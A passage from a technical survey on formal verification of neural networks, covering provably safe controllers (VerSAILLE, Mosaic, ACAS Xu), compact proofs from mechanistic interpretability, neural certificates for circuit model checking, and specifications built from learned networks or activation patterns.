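The second statement doesn't mention any particular network, so its proof would be the same length whether the network had 20 parameters or 20 billion. Only the first statement gets harder to prove as the network grows.

### VerSAILLE: from a safe envelope to a condition

The car moves in discrete steps, and its condition is linear. Real vehicles move continuously, which usually brings squares and products into the condition. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) handles these cases with a method called VerSAILLE and a companion called Mosaic.

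VerSAILLE begins with a control envelope, which is a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state without picking one. Their running example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking, and allows coasting or accelerating when there is enough room. School mechanics gives an idea of what "enough room" means. Suppose the car is closing the gap at speed u, can brake at rate B, and will choose its next action within T seconds. Accelerating at rate a is safe if

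```
gap  >  u·T + a·T²/2 + (u + a·T)²/(2B)
```

The first two terms are the distance the car gains on the other before its next decision, and the last is the distance it gains while braking afterwards, if it is still closing in. With u = 10 metres per second, B = 5, T = 1 and a = 2, the gap must exceed 25.4 metres.

The method then goes as follows:

1. A person models the vehicle's motion and the envelope in differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with differential equations. The person proves, in a proof assistant called KeYmaera X, that any controller staying inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time. As with the factorial program, the proof needs an invariant. People can also take a proved envelope from the control-theory literature, and tools exist to help find envelopes and invariants.
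2. A program called ModelPlex computes a formula from the envelope that states which new actions are allowed in which states.
3. The specification for the network is: for every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the ModelPlex formula.
4. A verifier checks the network against this specification. Teuber and colleagues proved a theorem that if the check succeeds, the system with the network in control inherits the envelope's safety guarantee.

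Again, the envelope contains a trivial safe controller that always brakes. People train a network because they also want comfort, fuel efficiency or few false alarms, which the envelope doesn't cover.

Step 4 used to be a practical obstacle, since standard verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical arrangement. Mosaic first replaces each curved constraint with linear bounds. It then divides the input space into regions so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same region repeatedly. For the aircraft example below, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000. The linear bounds can cause false alarms, so when the verifier reports a possible counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays on or stays off. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can check the original curved constraint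 using no more variables than the network has inputs. For ReLU networks, this makes the procedure sound and complete, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when there is one.

### Two safe networks out of eight

Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks for vertical collision avoidance, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. Jeannin and co-workers had already proved an envelope safe for this task, so the team didn't need to devise one. Their analysis covered every state in the invariant with a relative height of up to 8,000 feet, a vertical speed of up to 100 feet per second and between 6 and 40 seconds to a near-collision. They assumed that the other aircraft was flying level and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories.

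| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
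| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb, then to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented this. The unsafe networks took a long time to check because the method lists every bad region, which is useful for retraining or for deciding when a backup controller should take over. The first counterexample appeared within an hour and a half in every case, and within three minutes in the fastest.

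These results guarantee much more than the ACAS Xu properties do. A "safe" entry means that, in the model, following the network's advisories never leads to a near-collision, however long the encounter lasts. Other tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually give guarantees only for a limited time.

The team also trained a network to steer an airship through random wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed, as testing had not, that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely combinations of gusts could make it fail.

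The method doesn't scale far yet. The aircraft networks, with 270 units each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. Verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of units when proving local robustness, but they then cover only a tiny part of the input space. (The 20,000-unit car network is no contradiction, since it has two inputs and an easy linear condition.)

### Joining the two proofs by machine

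Different programs produce VerSAILLE's proofs about the physical system and the network, and according to Daggitt and colleagues, people had to join the two with pen and paper. Their 2026 paper, co-authored with Teuber, uses a program that exports the network's condition directly into the proof assistant. They repeated the crosswind proof in four proof assistants, each of which needed fewer than 1,000 lines of new compiler code. They also proved that a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin stays safe for unlimited time. Its network reads five numbers, including the patient's temperature and the current drug concentration, and outputs a dose. The proof about how the drug behaves in the body took about 1,200 lines, a sign of how much human work remains even for five inputs.

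The proof assistant still relies on the verifier's result without checking it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of certified drug delivery, describes a trusted chain of evidence between the verifier and the proof assistant as a central challenge.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same logic to a network that drives on a highway, and allows for reaction times and braking power that vary within bounds. Engineers can use the derived formula to verify the network beforehand, or they can install a shield, a small program that checks each action against the formula while the car is driving and replaces any that it forbids.

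### What the specification languages leave out

A verifier can check a derived condition only if people can express it in a language the verifier accepts. Cordeiro and colleagues found in 2025 that VNN-LIB, one such language, was verbose and couldn't express many conditions. It could refer to only one network at a time, and not to that network's hidden units. It had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly. It also couldn't refer to a dataset, which matters because people often want a property to hold only near realistic inputs, and a collection of examples may be their only description of those inputs.

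The file format for the networks, ONNX, has a similar weakness. Its documentation of convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, says only that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". ONNX also doesn't fix the order of additions, and on a real computer that order can change the result. A proof about "the network in this file" therefore leaves some doubt about which function it covers.

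*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems. It gives the language a formal grammar and semantics, and adds support for several networks, hidden layers and declared number types. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the paper defines the language relative to whatever semantics ONNX eventually gets. A working group has been preparing a definition for part of the ONNX format since 2024 but has announced no release date. Fixing these engineering problems would make specifications clearer but no easier to think of.

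### Safety without a definition of a pedestrian

An emergency braking system may use a network to recognise pedestrians in camera images, and a pedestrian is as hard to define in pixels as a cat. Some formal-methods researchers argue that people can instead specify what the whole system should do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object, and then derive what the camera network must do.

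In the crosswind example, if the sensor error can be as large as E metres, the algebra above leaves the network a margin of 3 − 1 − 3E. An error of 0.25 metres gives the 1.25 in the condition, an error of 0.5 metres leaves 0.5, and an error of two-thirds of a metre leaves no margin. So we can derive requirements for both the sensor and the controller from the safety claim instead of guessing them.

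If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, though, the requirement becomes that, for every image, the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true position. The true position isn't in the image file, so proving this would require a model of how roads, weather and lenses produce images. Writing that model is about as hard as defining a pedestrian. The system-level argument is therefore valuable for working out how accurate perception has to be, but it can't be used to prove that a network is that accurate. People can estimate the accuracy from test drives, but the guarantee is then statistical.

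The model of the environment must also be right. Two networks were safe when the other aircraft flew level, but when Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both. But a model can be too cautious. If a traffic model lets other drivers do anything at all, some of them will swerve into the car whatever it does, and no controller passes. Someone has to decide which behaviour to rule out, and the proof doesn't show whether they chose well.

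Finally, the network's role must be narrow. Each network in this section outputs a velocity change, an acceleration, an advisory or a dose, and equations describe what happens next. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle isn't easy to apply to language or vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

### A language model has no road

For a general-purpose language model, the hard part is W, the model of the world. Suppose the safety claim is that nobody builds a weapon with the language model's help. W would have to predict what each reader might do with each answer, given what they already know and what they could find elsewhere. No equations exist for this, and without W nobody can deduce ψ, however good verifiers become.

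The prospects are better when a language model has a narrow job. If one controlled the vancomycin device, the derivation of the condition would not change, because the second of the two statements holds for every controller f. Proving that the model meets the condition would be far beyond current tools, but a shield could check each proposed dose without that proof, using only the patient's state and the derived formula. The shield would have to get the patient's state from instruments, not from the language model's description, and it would need a safe fallback action.

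This also extends to some software. An operating system's rules are already formal, so engineers can state that an AI agent must never change files outside one folder, and can enforce this without knowing anything about the agent's weights. But this wouldn't guarantee that the code the agent writes in that folder is free of security holes, and someone might later install that code in a hospital. As the model is allowed to take more kinds of actions, W has to include more of the world, and people have equations for only a small part of the world. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which a later section examines, would have AI systems help write the rest of W.

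## Proof steps written by people and by networks

The proof for a larger network may need many more intermediate steps, which a person or a program must find. For ACAS Xu, the verifier found them from the weights alone, with no knowledge of how the network works. Researchers have tried two ways of supplying better steps. In one, people study a trained network until they understand it, then base a proof on that understanding. In the other, a small neural network generates candidate steps and a solver checks them. The second method has so far worked for circuits but not for large networks.

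### Finding the largest of four numbers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such explanations into proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, usually with K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, the part that decides how much weight each item in the input gets. Its weight matrices add up to 8,320 parameters. The specification is:

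```
for at least a fraction b of all possible lists:  model(list) = max(list)
```

The aim is to prove this for as large a b as possible. Such a guarantee is weaker than those in earlier sections, because b = 0.95 allows the model to fail on 5% of lists. The network has no practical use, since it is easy to write a program that finds a maximum. The team wanted the simplest setting for testing whether any proof could take less computation than running the model on every input.

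A computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million lists of four numbers, but trying every list of twenty would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

The team found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The model then copies whatever the head attends to, so it normally outputs the largest number. The team trained 151 models from different random starting points, and all of them behave similarly. They wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of one design, and ran them on every model.

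One strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, several smaller numbers in a list can't push the model further toward a wrong answer together than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number in the list (where the model gives its answer) and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is. Shorter proofs group the small numbers, assume the worst case for each group, and replace some matrices with simple approximations.

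| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: small numbers grouped | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Intervals were useless for the two-unit network because taking the worst case of two related quantities separately allows combinations that can't occur. The trick in the last row addresses this problem by first moving most of the shared variation into one of the two quantities. It doubles the proved accuracy for about the same amount of computation, but a person had to think of it.

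People can reuse the strategies once they have written them. The team applied them to 604 more models, including some for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for those lengths, in under two minutes.

### Errors that nobody can explain away

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify for larger models is "compounding structureless noise". In their small models, a table of the attention from each number to each other number consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so it approximates the table well.

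However, computing the table requires multiplying several weight matrices together, which a very short proof should avoid. When the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy guarantee was trivial.

In practice, the errors mostly don't add up like this, but a proof has to include a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason. If so, even very good interpretability research would leave a gap in the proof. They suggest arguments about typical errors might replace worst-case ones, but these wouldn't give the kind of guarantee people want from formal verification.

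### A new layer needs a new analysis

Their transformers lacked the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that sits beside attention in nearly every language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes one such block, with 512 ReLU units, in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the block's inputs and outputs, but had checked the connection between them only by running the model on every input.

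Yip and colleagues found that the block approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. Using this explanation, they could bound the block's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running every input. They called this the first rigorous case of compressing a nonlinear layer in this way.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a third task, in which networks read two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either account alone. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the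 models they trained. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound on accuracy too loose.

In these experiments, a new type of layer or task required a new analysis and a paper to explain it, while retraining a model or lengthening the list required no new ideas. Human effort therefore didn't increase with the parameter count. If that pattern holds, the labour for a language model would depend on how many different mechanisms it contains, which nobody knows. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models.

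### Training a network to supply the explanation

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, identifies the bottleneck as the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It proposes to get the explanation from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the values in all of a model's layers from one shared list of features. People would write a procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs once, and training would do the rest. The proof follows the gap between the model's real values and the crosscoder's reconstruction:

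```
gap after this layer  ≤  K × (gap after the previous layer)  +  new error in this layer
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference. If K were 2 everywhere, a gap of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. The team tested crosscoders on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. They got meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but the bounds for the whole model were vacuous (too loose to guarantee anything).

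Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit at the same time. When the team penalised such overlaps in training, the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input rose from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error also rose by 20%. The penalty may help with future proofs, but it has not yet led to one for a whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a similar gap in GPT-2, an older language model. Researchers use simpler networks as readable stand-ins for its layers, and the paper used a verifier to bound how far each stand-in could differ from the real computation when someone swaps words for synonyms. The fit got worse in later layers. Direct attacks also found larger mismatches there, so the trend was not only due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one stand-in with verification in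 mind cut its proved bound by about 90%.

The results for separate layers don't yet combine into one proof. Verifiers can't carry a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set at each layer. Nobody has proved that each set contains every value the earlier layers could produce.

### Ranking functions and invariants

Trained networks have been more successful at supplying proof steps for circuits. A circuit moves from one state to the next at each tick of a clock. Engineers want guarantees that, over an endless run, something bad never happens (a safety property) or something good eventually does (a liveness property).

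The usual proof of a safety property is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that no step can leave. For liveness, the proof is a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number, zero or greater, that falls at every step until the good thing happens. Such a number can't fall forever, so the good thing must happen. In the factorial program, N was a ranking function.

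Suppose a circuit has three states and must eventually finish:

```
state:   waiting  →  working  →  finished  (and stays there)
rank:       2           1            0
```

The rank falls from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, which proves the property. If a network instead output ranks of 1, 1 and 0, the check would fail on the step from waiting to working. A program would add that step to the training data and try again.

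Suppose the circuit stores its three states in two bits. One of the four bit patterns is then unused, and the circuit might stay in that pattern forever if it got there. In that case no ranking function can cover all four patterns, because its value can't fall when the state stays the same. But the set {waiting, working, finished} is an invariant, meaning that the circuit starts in it and no step leaves it. The ranking function therefore only has to work inside that set.

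Real circuits have too many states to list, so someone has to find a formula for the rank. Control engineers have a similar task with Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes these functions as usually crafted by hand, often from the physics of the system.

### Learning the certificate and checking it

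In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, from the University of Birmingham and Amazon Web Services, train a small neural network to compute the rank. They train it on random simulations of the circuit until its ranks behave correctly on all of them. A solver then checks whether the ranks behave incorrectly on any possible step. It needs to consider only one step at a time, because a rank that behaves correctly on every step also does so on an endless run.

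For more complicated liveness properties, a program turns the specification into a small automaton that detects violations. The rank must fall whenever the automaton is in certain marked states and must never rise in the other states. A run that violated the specification would visit the marked states infinitely often, which is impossible because the rank cannot fall infinitely many times.

One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills to 7 items and empties to 0. To prove that it always becomes full again, the network computes the number of steps left until the buffer is next full, plus one. The network needs only three hidden units to do this.

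The main experiments used networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units, on 194 liveness tasks from ten circuit designs. With five hours per task, the method solved 180. A leading commercial tool solved 156, and two academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, solved 117 and 57. Training usually took less than five minutes, and on 97% of tasks it was faster than the check. The method solved none of the ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training stopped making progress.

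Its successor, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, learns an invariant and a ranking function together. A network gives every state a number, and the states at or below a learned threshold form the invariant. The suite has 634 tasks from eleven designs:

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
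| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The new method solved slightly more tasks overall than nuXmv, 554 to 540, but the older tools were better on pure safety. Its advantage in speed was larger, and it was at least ten times faster than the best of the others on 52% of the combined tasks. Giacobbe and colleagues built the suite themselves from textbook-level designs, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other work.

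Some of these "neural" certificates are just linear formulas, because the method tries a linear formula first and adds hidden units only if that fails. Linear formulas alone were enough for 48% of the tasks, compared with 87% for the full method.

### Why nobody has to trust the guess

The network that proposes a ranking function can be badly trained, or even malicious, without making a false property look proved. If its suggestion is wrong, the solver finds a step that breaks it. The trusted base contains the solver and the programs that translate the circuit, the specification and the certificate into formulas, but it doesn't contain the training process. Even the rounding problem disappears, because the certificate uses only whole-number arithmetic by the time the solver checks it. (The solver can't catch a wrong specification in this way, as a later section explains.)

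The same holds for language models that propose proof steps. In *CIll* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 reads a circuit's source code and suggests helper invariants, which rIC3 then checks. *NeuroAbs* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write simplified versions of parts of a circuit, and the solver Z3 confirms that each version allows everything the original can do. So the generator need not match the best current AI systems, which weakens the circularity worry for this layer of the work. Poor suggestions can still slow the prover down by giving it too many helper invariants. *Large Lemma Miners*, a 2025 paper on language models that write inductive proofs for hardware, calls its method "only a first step" and leaves larger designs to future work.

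Compact proofs have a similar safeguard. Wu and colleagues require that their verifier never report more than the true accuracy, whatever explanation someone gives it, so a wrong explanation only weakens the bound. Compact proofs take more human work than circuit proofs, however, because people had to devise a way of using the explanation for each kind of network and show that it was sound, while the conditions on invariants and ranking functions are the same for every circuit design.

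### From circuits to a large network

Neural model checking verifies circuits, and the only neural network involved is the tiny one that serves as the certificate. To verify a large network this way, researchers would have to treat the network as the system and its layers as the steps. A generator would propose a set of possible values for each layer. A checker would confirm that the inputs lie in the first set, that each layer maps its set into the next, and that everything in the last set satisfies the specification. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, so the proof needs no ranking function.

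Each check would be much harder than for a circuit. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers has about 200 million parameters per layer, more than the largest whole network in the 2026 verification competition. Checking was already the slow part for textbook circuits and for certificates with 13 hidden units. The proposed sets would also have to be simple enough to check but tight enough to be useful. If they ignore how the values in a layer depend on one another, the errors compound as they did for Gross and colleagues.

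A chatbot has a loop, and its state includes everything written so far. A ranking function could in principle prove that an AI agent eventually stops, but the method of Giacobbe and colleagues doesn't yet handle text of variable length, even in ordinary systems. It also requires the property to be written in terms of signals that are either on or off, such as "buffer full". For a property like "never helps anyone build a weapon", someone would first have to supply a signal that switches on when an answer is dangerous, and the obvious way to produce that signal is with another neural network.

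## Recognising a stop sign: learned concepts inside the specification

An engineer may want a self-driving car to brake whenever a stop sign is in view. A stop sign, like a cat or a pedestrian, is very hard to define in pixels. It may be near or far, tilted, faded or half hidden by a branch, and each of these changes alters thousands of pixel values. Xie and colleagues argue that anyone who could write the definition wouldn't need machine learning.

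Their remedy is to train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and to use it inside the specification. They call g a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", the specification becomes:

```
for every picture x:  if g(x) = yes  then  f(x) = decelerate
```

People can write this line easily because g's weights serve as the missing definition of a stop sign. How well they do so depends on g's training.

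### Two networks in one formula

Xie and colleagues write such rules in NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), which borrows its layout from Hoare's logic for ordinary programs:

```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  ∧  y2 ← g(x2)
{ if y2 = yes  then  y1 = decelerate }
```

The first line is the precondition that both networks receive the same picture. The second line runs the networks and stores their outputs, and the third is the postcondition. A NESAL rule can contain several specification networks, or the same network twice, so it can also express robustness and fairness.

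A specification network can also describe which inputs are realistic. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and it usually reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data. The specification can therefore restrict a rule to pictures that the autoencoder reconstructs with an error below some limit. Without this restriction, the rule often has counterexamples that no camera would record.

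The verification condition contains a copy of each network. For a toy version, suppose a picture is a single number x between 0 and 1, and it shows a stop sign exactly when x is at least 0.5. Each network has one ReLU unit:

```
u = max(0, x − 0.55)      f brakes if u > 0
v = max(0, x − 0.6)       g outputs yes if v > 0
```

With each ReLU written out as two if-then constraints, the condition is:

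```
for all real numbers x, u, v:

(   0 ≤ x  ∧  x ≤ 1
  ∧ (x > 0.55  ⟹  u = x − 0.55)  ∧  (x ≤ 0.55  ⟹  u = 0)
  ∧ (x > 0.6   ⟹  v = x − 0.6)   ∧  (x ≤ 0.6   ⟹  v = 0)   )
⟹  ( v > 0  ⟹  u > 0 )
```

It is true, because any x above 0.6 is also above 0.55. A program can still compute the condition by copying weights, this time from two files. Xie and colleagues built their prototype by extending Marabou to accept several networks, track which variable belongs to which network, and report counterexamples that involve more than one network. Marabou's core needed no substantial changes, since two networks together form a larger set of constraints.

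### When the specification network is wrong

The number 0.5, where stop signs really begin, appears nowhere in the condition. The verifier compares f only with g, so what a proof establishes about a picture depends on whether g is right about it. For pictures that do show a sign, there are four cases:

| Picture | g | f | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 0.6 | right | right | f brakes for every such picture |
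| no such x | right | wrong | this never happens, since it would be a counterexample |
| x above 0.55, up to 0.6 | wrong | right | nothing, although f does brake |
| x from 0.5 to 0.55 | wrong | wrong | nothing, and the car drives past the sign |

For x between 0.5 and 0.55 the car fails to stop, yet the proof is perfectly valid.

g can also be wrong in the other direction. If its threshold were 0.4, it would detect signs that aren't there, and the formula would require f to brake for them. An f with the ideal threshold of 0.5 would then fail verification, with x = 0.45 as the counterexample, although the mistake is g's. Any f that passed would repeat all of g's false alarms.

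A proof shows that f brakes for every stop sign that g detects. If g detects 99% of the stop signs on some set of roads, f must brake for at least 99% of them too. The 99% comes from testing g, however, so the guarantee about real signs is statistical. People could get a similar figure by testing f on the same pictures, but the proof also guarantees that f brakes for every untested picture on which g outputs yes.

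The rule is also only partial, so a car that always brakes satisfies it. A car that carries g and brakes whenever g outputs yes also satisfies it, and that car would need no verifier. A proof about f is more valuable if one carefully tested g can serve as the reference for many manufacturers' networks.

The developer of a language model could use a classifier of dangerous answers in the same way:

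```
for every prompt x:  g(x, f(x)) = harmless
```

A proof would show that the model never gives an answer that the classifier flags. It wouldn't rule out dangerous answers that the classifier misses, and those are the ones an attacker would look for. The verification condition would also contain both models, so it would be even larger than a condition on the language model alone.

### Traffic signs and digits

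Xie and colleagues tried their prototype on two collections of pictures: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the first ten of the 43 classes in a German traffic-sign collection. They didn't test braking, but used three simpler properties:

- Property 1: if g, a detector for one class, recognises a picture, then f assigns the picture to that class.
- Property 2: if an autoencoder reconstructs a picture well and f assigns it to a given class, then f's confidence is above a threshold.
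- Property 3: the outputs of f and g, two networks for the same task, never differ by more than a set amount.

| Property | Pictures | Inputs | Hidden units in f | Hidden units in g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | digits | 784 | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| 1 | signs | 256 | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | all proved |
| 2 | digits | 196 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | counterexamples |
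| 2 | signs | 256 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | counterexamples |
| 3 | digits | 784 | 3 layers of 20 | 3 layers of 20 | counterexamples |
| 3 | signs | 256 | 3 layers of 35 | 3 layers of 35 | counterexamples |

There were 2,200 verification tasks, counting different thresholds and five repetitions with newly trained networks. Each task had a time limit of 30 minutes on a laptop processor, which the prototype exceeded on only one benchmark. The number of counterexamples isn't surprising, because the team hadn't trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and properties 1 and 3 cover every possible grid of pixel values, including noise to which two networks may react quite differently.

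The proofs are harder to explain. In those tasks f had about 4,000 parameters and g about 1,400, and the team had shrunk the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels. They believe the networks satisfied property 1 because of the low resolution. Another possible explanation is that g never outputs yes, which would satisfy property 1 whatever f does. The paper gives no accuracy figures for its detectors that would rule this out.

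The autoencoder had a clearer benefit. When the team removed it from property 2, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none that they found looked close to the original dataset. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples were much more meaningful, which helps people find out what is wrong with a network.

To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train g on different data from f, and they recommend a different architecture and different training settings as well. They suggest that companies could share specification networks in public collections, and that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. They tested none of these safeguards. No experiment measured whether different data or architectures made shared errors rarer, and in five of the six set-ups the hidden layers of f and g had the same sizes.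 (A later section takes up whether separately built systems fail independently.)

### Patterns from the network itself

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, took the specification from the very network they wanted to verify. They had noticed that pictures of the same class tend to switch the same ReLU units on and off, even when their pixels differ a great deal. A neural activation pattern is a list of units that must be on and units that must be off, with no requirement for the rest. They find the pattern for a class by counting:

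1. Run the network on every training picture with that label.
2. For each unit, compute the fraction of these pictures for which it is on.
3. Choose a cut-off q, such as 0.99. If the fraction is at least q, the pattern requires the unit to be on. If it is at most 1 − q, the pattern requires the unit to be off. Otherwise the unit is free.

In a six-unit example from the paper, eight of the ten points in one class produce (on, off, off, on, off, on). The other two differ only in having the second unit on. With a cut-off of q = 1, the pattern leaves the second unit free, and all ten points follow it. With q = 0.8, the pattern requires that unit to be off, and only eight points follow it. A lower cut-off therefore gives a stricter pattern that covers fewer inputs.

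The specification for the digit 1 is then:

```
for every picture x:  if x follows the pattern for 1  then  f(x) = 1
```

The pattern also makes the proof easier. It fixes each of its units as on or off, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

The main test used an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units. With a cut-off of q = 0.99, Marabou proved the rule for the digit 1 over the whole input space, and 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1 (84%) follow the pattern. For the other digits, the share is between 71% and 82% at the same cut-off. Robustness specifications centred on the training pictures cover none of the test pictures, because two pictures of the same digit normally differ by much more than the changes for which verifiers can prove robustness.

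A pattern can be too loose. With q = 1, 99% of the test pictures of a 1 follow the pattern, but so do eight pictures with other labels. For any two digits, the team could construct an input that follows both patterns. With q = 0.99, they proved that no input can follow both.

The photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder to verify. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with local robustness and checked each picture against only one wrong class. They chose seven pictures for which the network was not robust. With their strictest pattern and a perturbation ten times larger, the verifier proved the combined property for three of the seven.

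### A learning algorithm for specifications

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which verification needs the definitions that people use machine learning to avoid writing. The paper concludes that specifications need their own learning algorithm, and offers one that removes unnecessary requirements from activation patterns. The algorithm drops the requirement on one unit at a time, and keeps the change only if the verifier Marabou can still prove the rule. For three digits, this removed about a third of the requirements and produced patterns that cover 97–99% of the test pictures, using more than 700 calls to Marabou per digit. A randomised version needed about 30 calls and covered about 93%.

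The team also found patterns in VGG-19, a large image classifier, using the 8,192 units of its fully connected layers. They said a network that large was impossible to verify at the time, so they tested the patterns instead. None of the adversarial images they generated followed the pattern of the original class, which is encouraging but not a proof.

An activation pattern is in effect a specification network made from f's own hidden layers, so many of the specification's mistakes will also be mistakes in f. If f mistakes stop signs with a certain sticker for speed limit signs, pictures of them may follow the pattern for speed limits, and the proof then guarantees that f will label them as speed limits. The 2022 paper includes a digit labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 2, and the network classifies it as a 2. Geng and colleagues argue that people would also doubt the labels of such pictures.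 They may be right, but the proof can't show whether a picture's label is doubtful.

Verification can still reveal inconsistent behaviour in a network, but not an error that the network makes consistently. For example, it can reveal inputs that activate the units typical of a 1 but receive a different label.

A pattern also refers to particular units in one network, so it may mean nothing after retraining. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this by extracting specifications from existing reference algorithms for similar tasks in computer systems. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and people can compare them with what they know about the task. But this requires a suitable algorithm, and nobody has one that recognises stop signs without machine learning.

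### AutoSpec and rules from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from labelled data without examining the network. It trains a decision tree, which divides the data by simple tests on one input variable at a time until the cases in each branch have similar labels. Each branch corresponds to a box in the input space. A program turns each branch into a rule requiring the output for any input in its box to be the most common label there, or to lie within one standard deviation of the average.

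One experiment used a network that predicts the next data rate on a mobile connection from the previous four. The team wrote rules by hand for comparison. For example, on a scale from 0 to 9, rates of 0, 2, 4 and 6 should lead to 8. They also tried dividing the input space into a regular grid.

| Source of the rules | Cases covered | Covered cases in which the rule was right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 89.6% |
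| Regular grid | 99.6% | 77.6% |
| AutoSpec | over 99.9% | 71.9% |

AutoSpec's rules covered far more cases than the rules people wrote, but they were wrong more often. In 28% of the cases they covered, the true data rate fell outside the required range, so a perfect predictor would violate the specification. The simple grid did better on coverage and accuracy combined.

With more inputs, the results varied widely. Human experts couldn't write rules for detecting network attacks from 78 numbers or for identifying a radio beam from 4,096 numbers. AutoSpec's rules for network attacks were right in 99.96% of the cases they covered, but its rules for radio beams were right in only 43% of cases.

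Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each rule. With N independent cases, it holds with probability 1 − p that

```
true accuracy  ≥  measured accuracy  −  √( ln(1/p) / (2N) )
```

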